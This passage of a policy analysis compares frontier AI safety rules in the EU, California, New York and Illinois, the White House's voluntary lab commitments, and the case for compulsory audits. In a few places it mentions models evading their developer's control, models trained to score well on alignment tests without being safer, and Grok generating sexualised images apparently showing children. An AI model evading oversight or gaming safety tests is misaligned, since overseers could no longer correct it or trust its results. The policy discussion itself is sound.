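| Harms | CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, plus other systemic risks the company identifies | Catastrophic risks, such as help with CBRN weapons or a model evading its developer's control |
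| Responsible staff | Assign responsibility for systemic risks and provide enough people, money and computing power | Describe internal governance in a published framework |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with exceptions | Disclose how far outsiders took part, with no minimum |
| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
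| What the public sees | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | The framework, and a report with each new frontier model |

The code comes closest to a legal duty to have a risk team. Its commitment on "systemic risk responsibility allocation" covers four jobs. Someone has to oversee the company's risk management, for example a committee of the board. Managers have to take responsibility for particular risks, other staff have to support and monitor their work, and someone has to provide assurance that the system is working, through internal or external audits. Outsiders need to know who does these jobs, among other things, to check a company's claim about its risk team. But companies send their full framework to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

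The code's rule on outside evaluators has two main exceptions. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is similar in safety to one that has already passed assessment, or if it looked early and couldn't find anyone qualified. The second exception is understandable while there are so few good evaluators, though it gives a company little reason to search hard. The code also requires companies to give suitable outsiders free access to a model after release and not to retaliate against those who test it responsibly. This partly addresses the concern that a critical evaluator will lose access next time.

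California relies more on public disclosure. A developer must publish its framework, explain any important change within 30 days and publish a report with each new frontier model. It can redact trade secrets and details that would threaten security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. The public doesn't see these summaries, even though a model used internally could evade its developer's control and do harm before anyone outside the company knows the model exists.

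SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and protects safety staff who report serious dangers. In practice these two rules may matter more than the duty to publish. Unlike scorecards, they create a risk that a company that exaggerates its tests will be reported by an employee who knows better.

### New York and Illinois

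New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, a fifth of the time California usually allows. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The state has already opened registration for the companies covered.

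Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect on the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that it also requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. No other state had passed such a requirement. A developer in California can comply by disclosing that outsiders played almost no part in its assessments, but Illinois's annual audit removes that option.

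### The harms that the laws leave out

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot conversation about grooming a child or a false story about a polling station will not come near those thresholds. California can therefore require a company to provide extensive evidence on biological weapons while allowing its report to cover CSAM in one line.

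In early 2026, Grok generated thousands of sexualised images that appeared to show children. These wouldn't count as a critical safety incident under SB 53, because the law's definition covers deaths, injuries and loss of control over a model. X and xAI faced investigations under other laws.

The EU code is somewhat broader. It lists CSAM and false content among the examples companies should consider when they look for systemic risks beyond the four that every signatory must assess. A company could therefore consider them briefly and conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. One of the four is harmful manipulation, which covers large influence campaigns but not ordinary factual errors. The EU's ban on nudification apps and AI-generated CSAM requires reasonable safeguards, which is different from requiring companies to publish results.

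A disclosure law limited to catastrophic risks is easier to pass and enforce, and existing criminal and election laws already cover CSAM and some kinds of deception. But those existing laws mostly apply after someone has done harm, and parents and researchers can't learn from them how often a model fails. Lawmakers could fill much of this gap, with little extra effort for developers, by requiring them to publish basic results for each harm they say they test for.

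### The White House deadline

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* explains that a June 2026 order created no licences, required no safety tests and gave the government no power to stop a launch. In September, six companies signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as continuing self-regulation, with a focus on independent audits and internal controls.

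The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have promised:

| Promise | Due by |
| --- | --- |
| Set up a team inside the company to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
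| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Make public a dated plan for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum company standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

The deadline for hiring auditors isn't a legal requirement. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord nonbinding. The companies have promised only to hire an auditor, with no deadline for completing the audit. A company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on 30 December with a firm that has not yet examined its models.

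Anthropic and OpenAI should easily keep the promise to form a safety team, since they already have several. The promise is a better test of SpaceX, because the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. If xAI publishes a name, remit and headcount for one in January, the accord will have achieved something that two years of outside criticism didn't.

The pledge to hire an auditor may also require less than it suggests. In its October announcement, Anthropic described it as a pledge to work with "auditors or evaluators". An evaluator may only test a model for a few weeks, as outsiders have done since GPT-4, while an audit in Brundage's sense would check the company's claims against its internal records. The companies could clarify the arrangement by publishing the auditor's name, what it is allowed to see and whether it can publish its findings without permission.

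### Bills in Congress

Congress has not made any of this compulsory. In September 2025, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to put advanced models through a testing programme at the Department of Energy before deployment. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, though senators could introduce it again.

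The developer Anthropic also shared a draft bill with Congress, which was leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls it a variation on the Frontier Act, a rival federal proposal, and considers it stronger in some ways and weaker in others. His main objection is that it would override so much state law that passing it might be no better than passing nothing. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, also argues that the draft would make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

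Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had supported SB 53 when that was politically risky and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. Companies have a reasonable case for one national rule instead of several overlapping ones. But a federal law could displace Illinois's audits before they begin in 2028, so a weak national standard might leave the public with less than it has been promised.

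### Should audits be compulsory?

Voluntary outside assessments mostly cover the companies that need them least. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR assessed the danger from AI agents used inside companies. The participants were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which are also the top four companies in the Future of Life Institute's index. A company that expects a bad result can decline to take part unless the law requires it.

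Developers' most serious objection to disclosure is confidentiality. Anthropic points out that some of the evidence would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its training methods. This is a good argument against publishing everything, but it strengthens the case for audits, since an auditor can read evidence that can't be made public. The terms of METR's November review are a workable compromise, because they let the company remove secrets and let the auditor tell readers whether anything important is missing.

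Cost seems a weaker objection for companies of this size. A $5 million audit would cost a company just above the $500 million threshold about 1% of its annual revenue, and OpenAI or Google a far smaller share. Finding skilled auditors is harder than paying for them. If every large developer needs an auditor at once, the few experienced organisations may have to spread their staff thinly or leave the work to firms with more expertise in accounting than in AI.

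Independence is even harder to achieve. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Accountants with such ties might have to refuse the job. METR's published criticism of Anthropic suggests that the ties haven't silenced it. But Gyges is right about authority, because Anthropic can ask METR to leave, which a bank can't do to its supervisor.

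Putting the government in charge might not solve this. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the federal centre for AI standards, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been told to report informally to a White House office. An administration that wants American companies to win the AI race may not welcome bad news about them. A law could instead require a regulator to choose the auditor from an approved list and charge the developer a fee, so that neither the company nor a politician decides who gets the next contract.

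It is also unclear whether auditors know how to do the job. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports questions about the state of the science and the field's independence. Cotra points out that developers may have trained their models to do well on alignment tests without making them any safer, and argues that the evidence should be public so that researchers can work out better standards. If only a few auditors see it under confidentiality agreements, the rest of the field can't learn from their mistakes.

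Nobody can yet certify that the risk from misalignment is low, so if a law required auditors to give a pass or fail on that question, the result would not deserve much trust. This is a reason to limit what the first compulsory audits try to decide. Auditors can already establish whether a test used the released model, how many requests it contained, whether a named team exists and whether anyone counted a missing survey answer as a "no".
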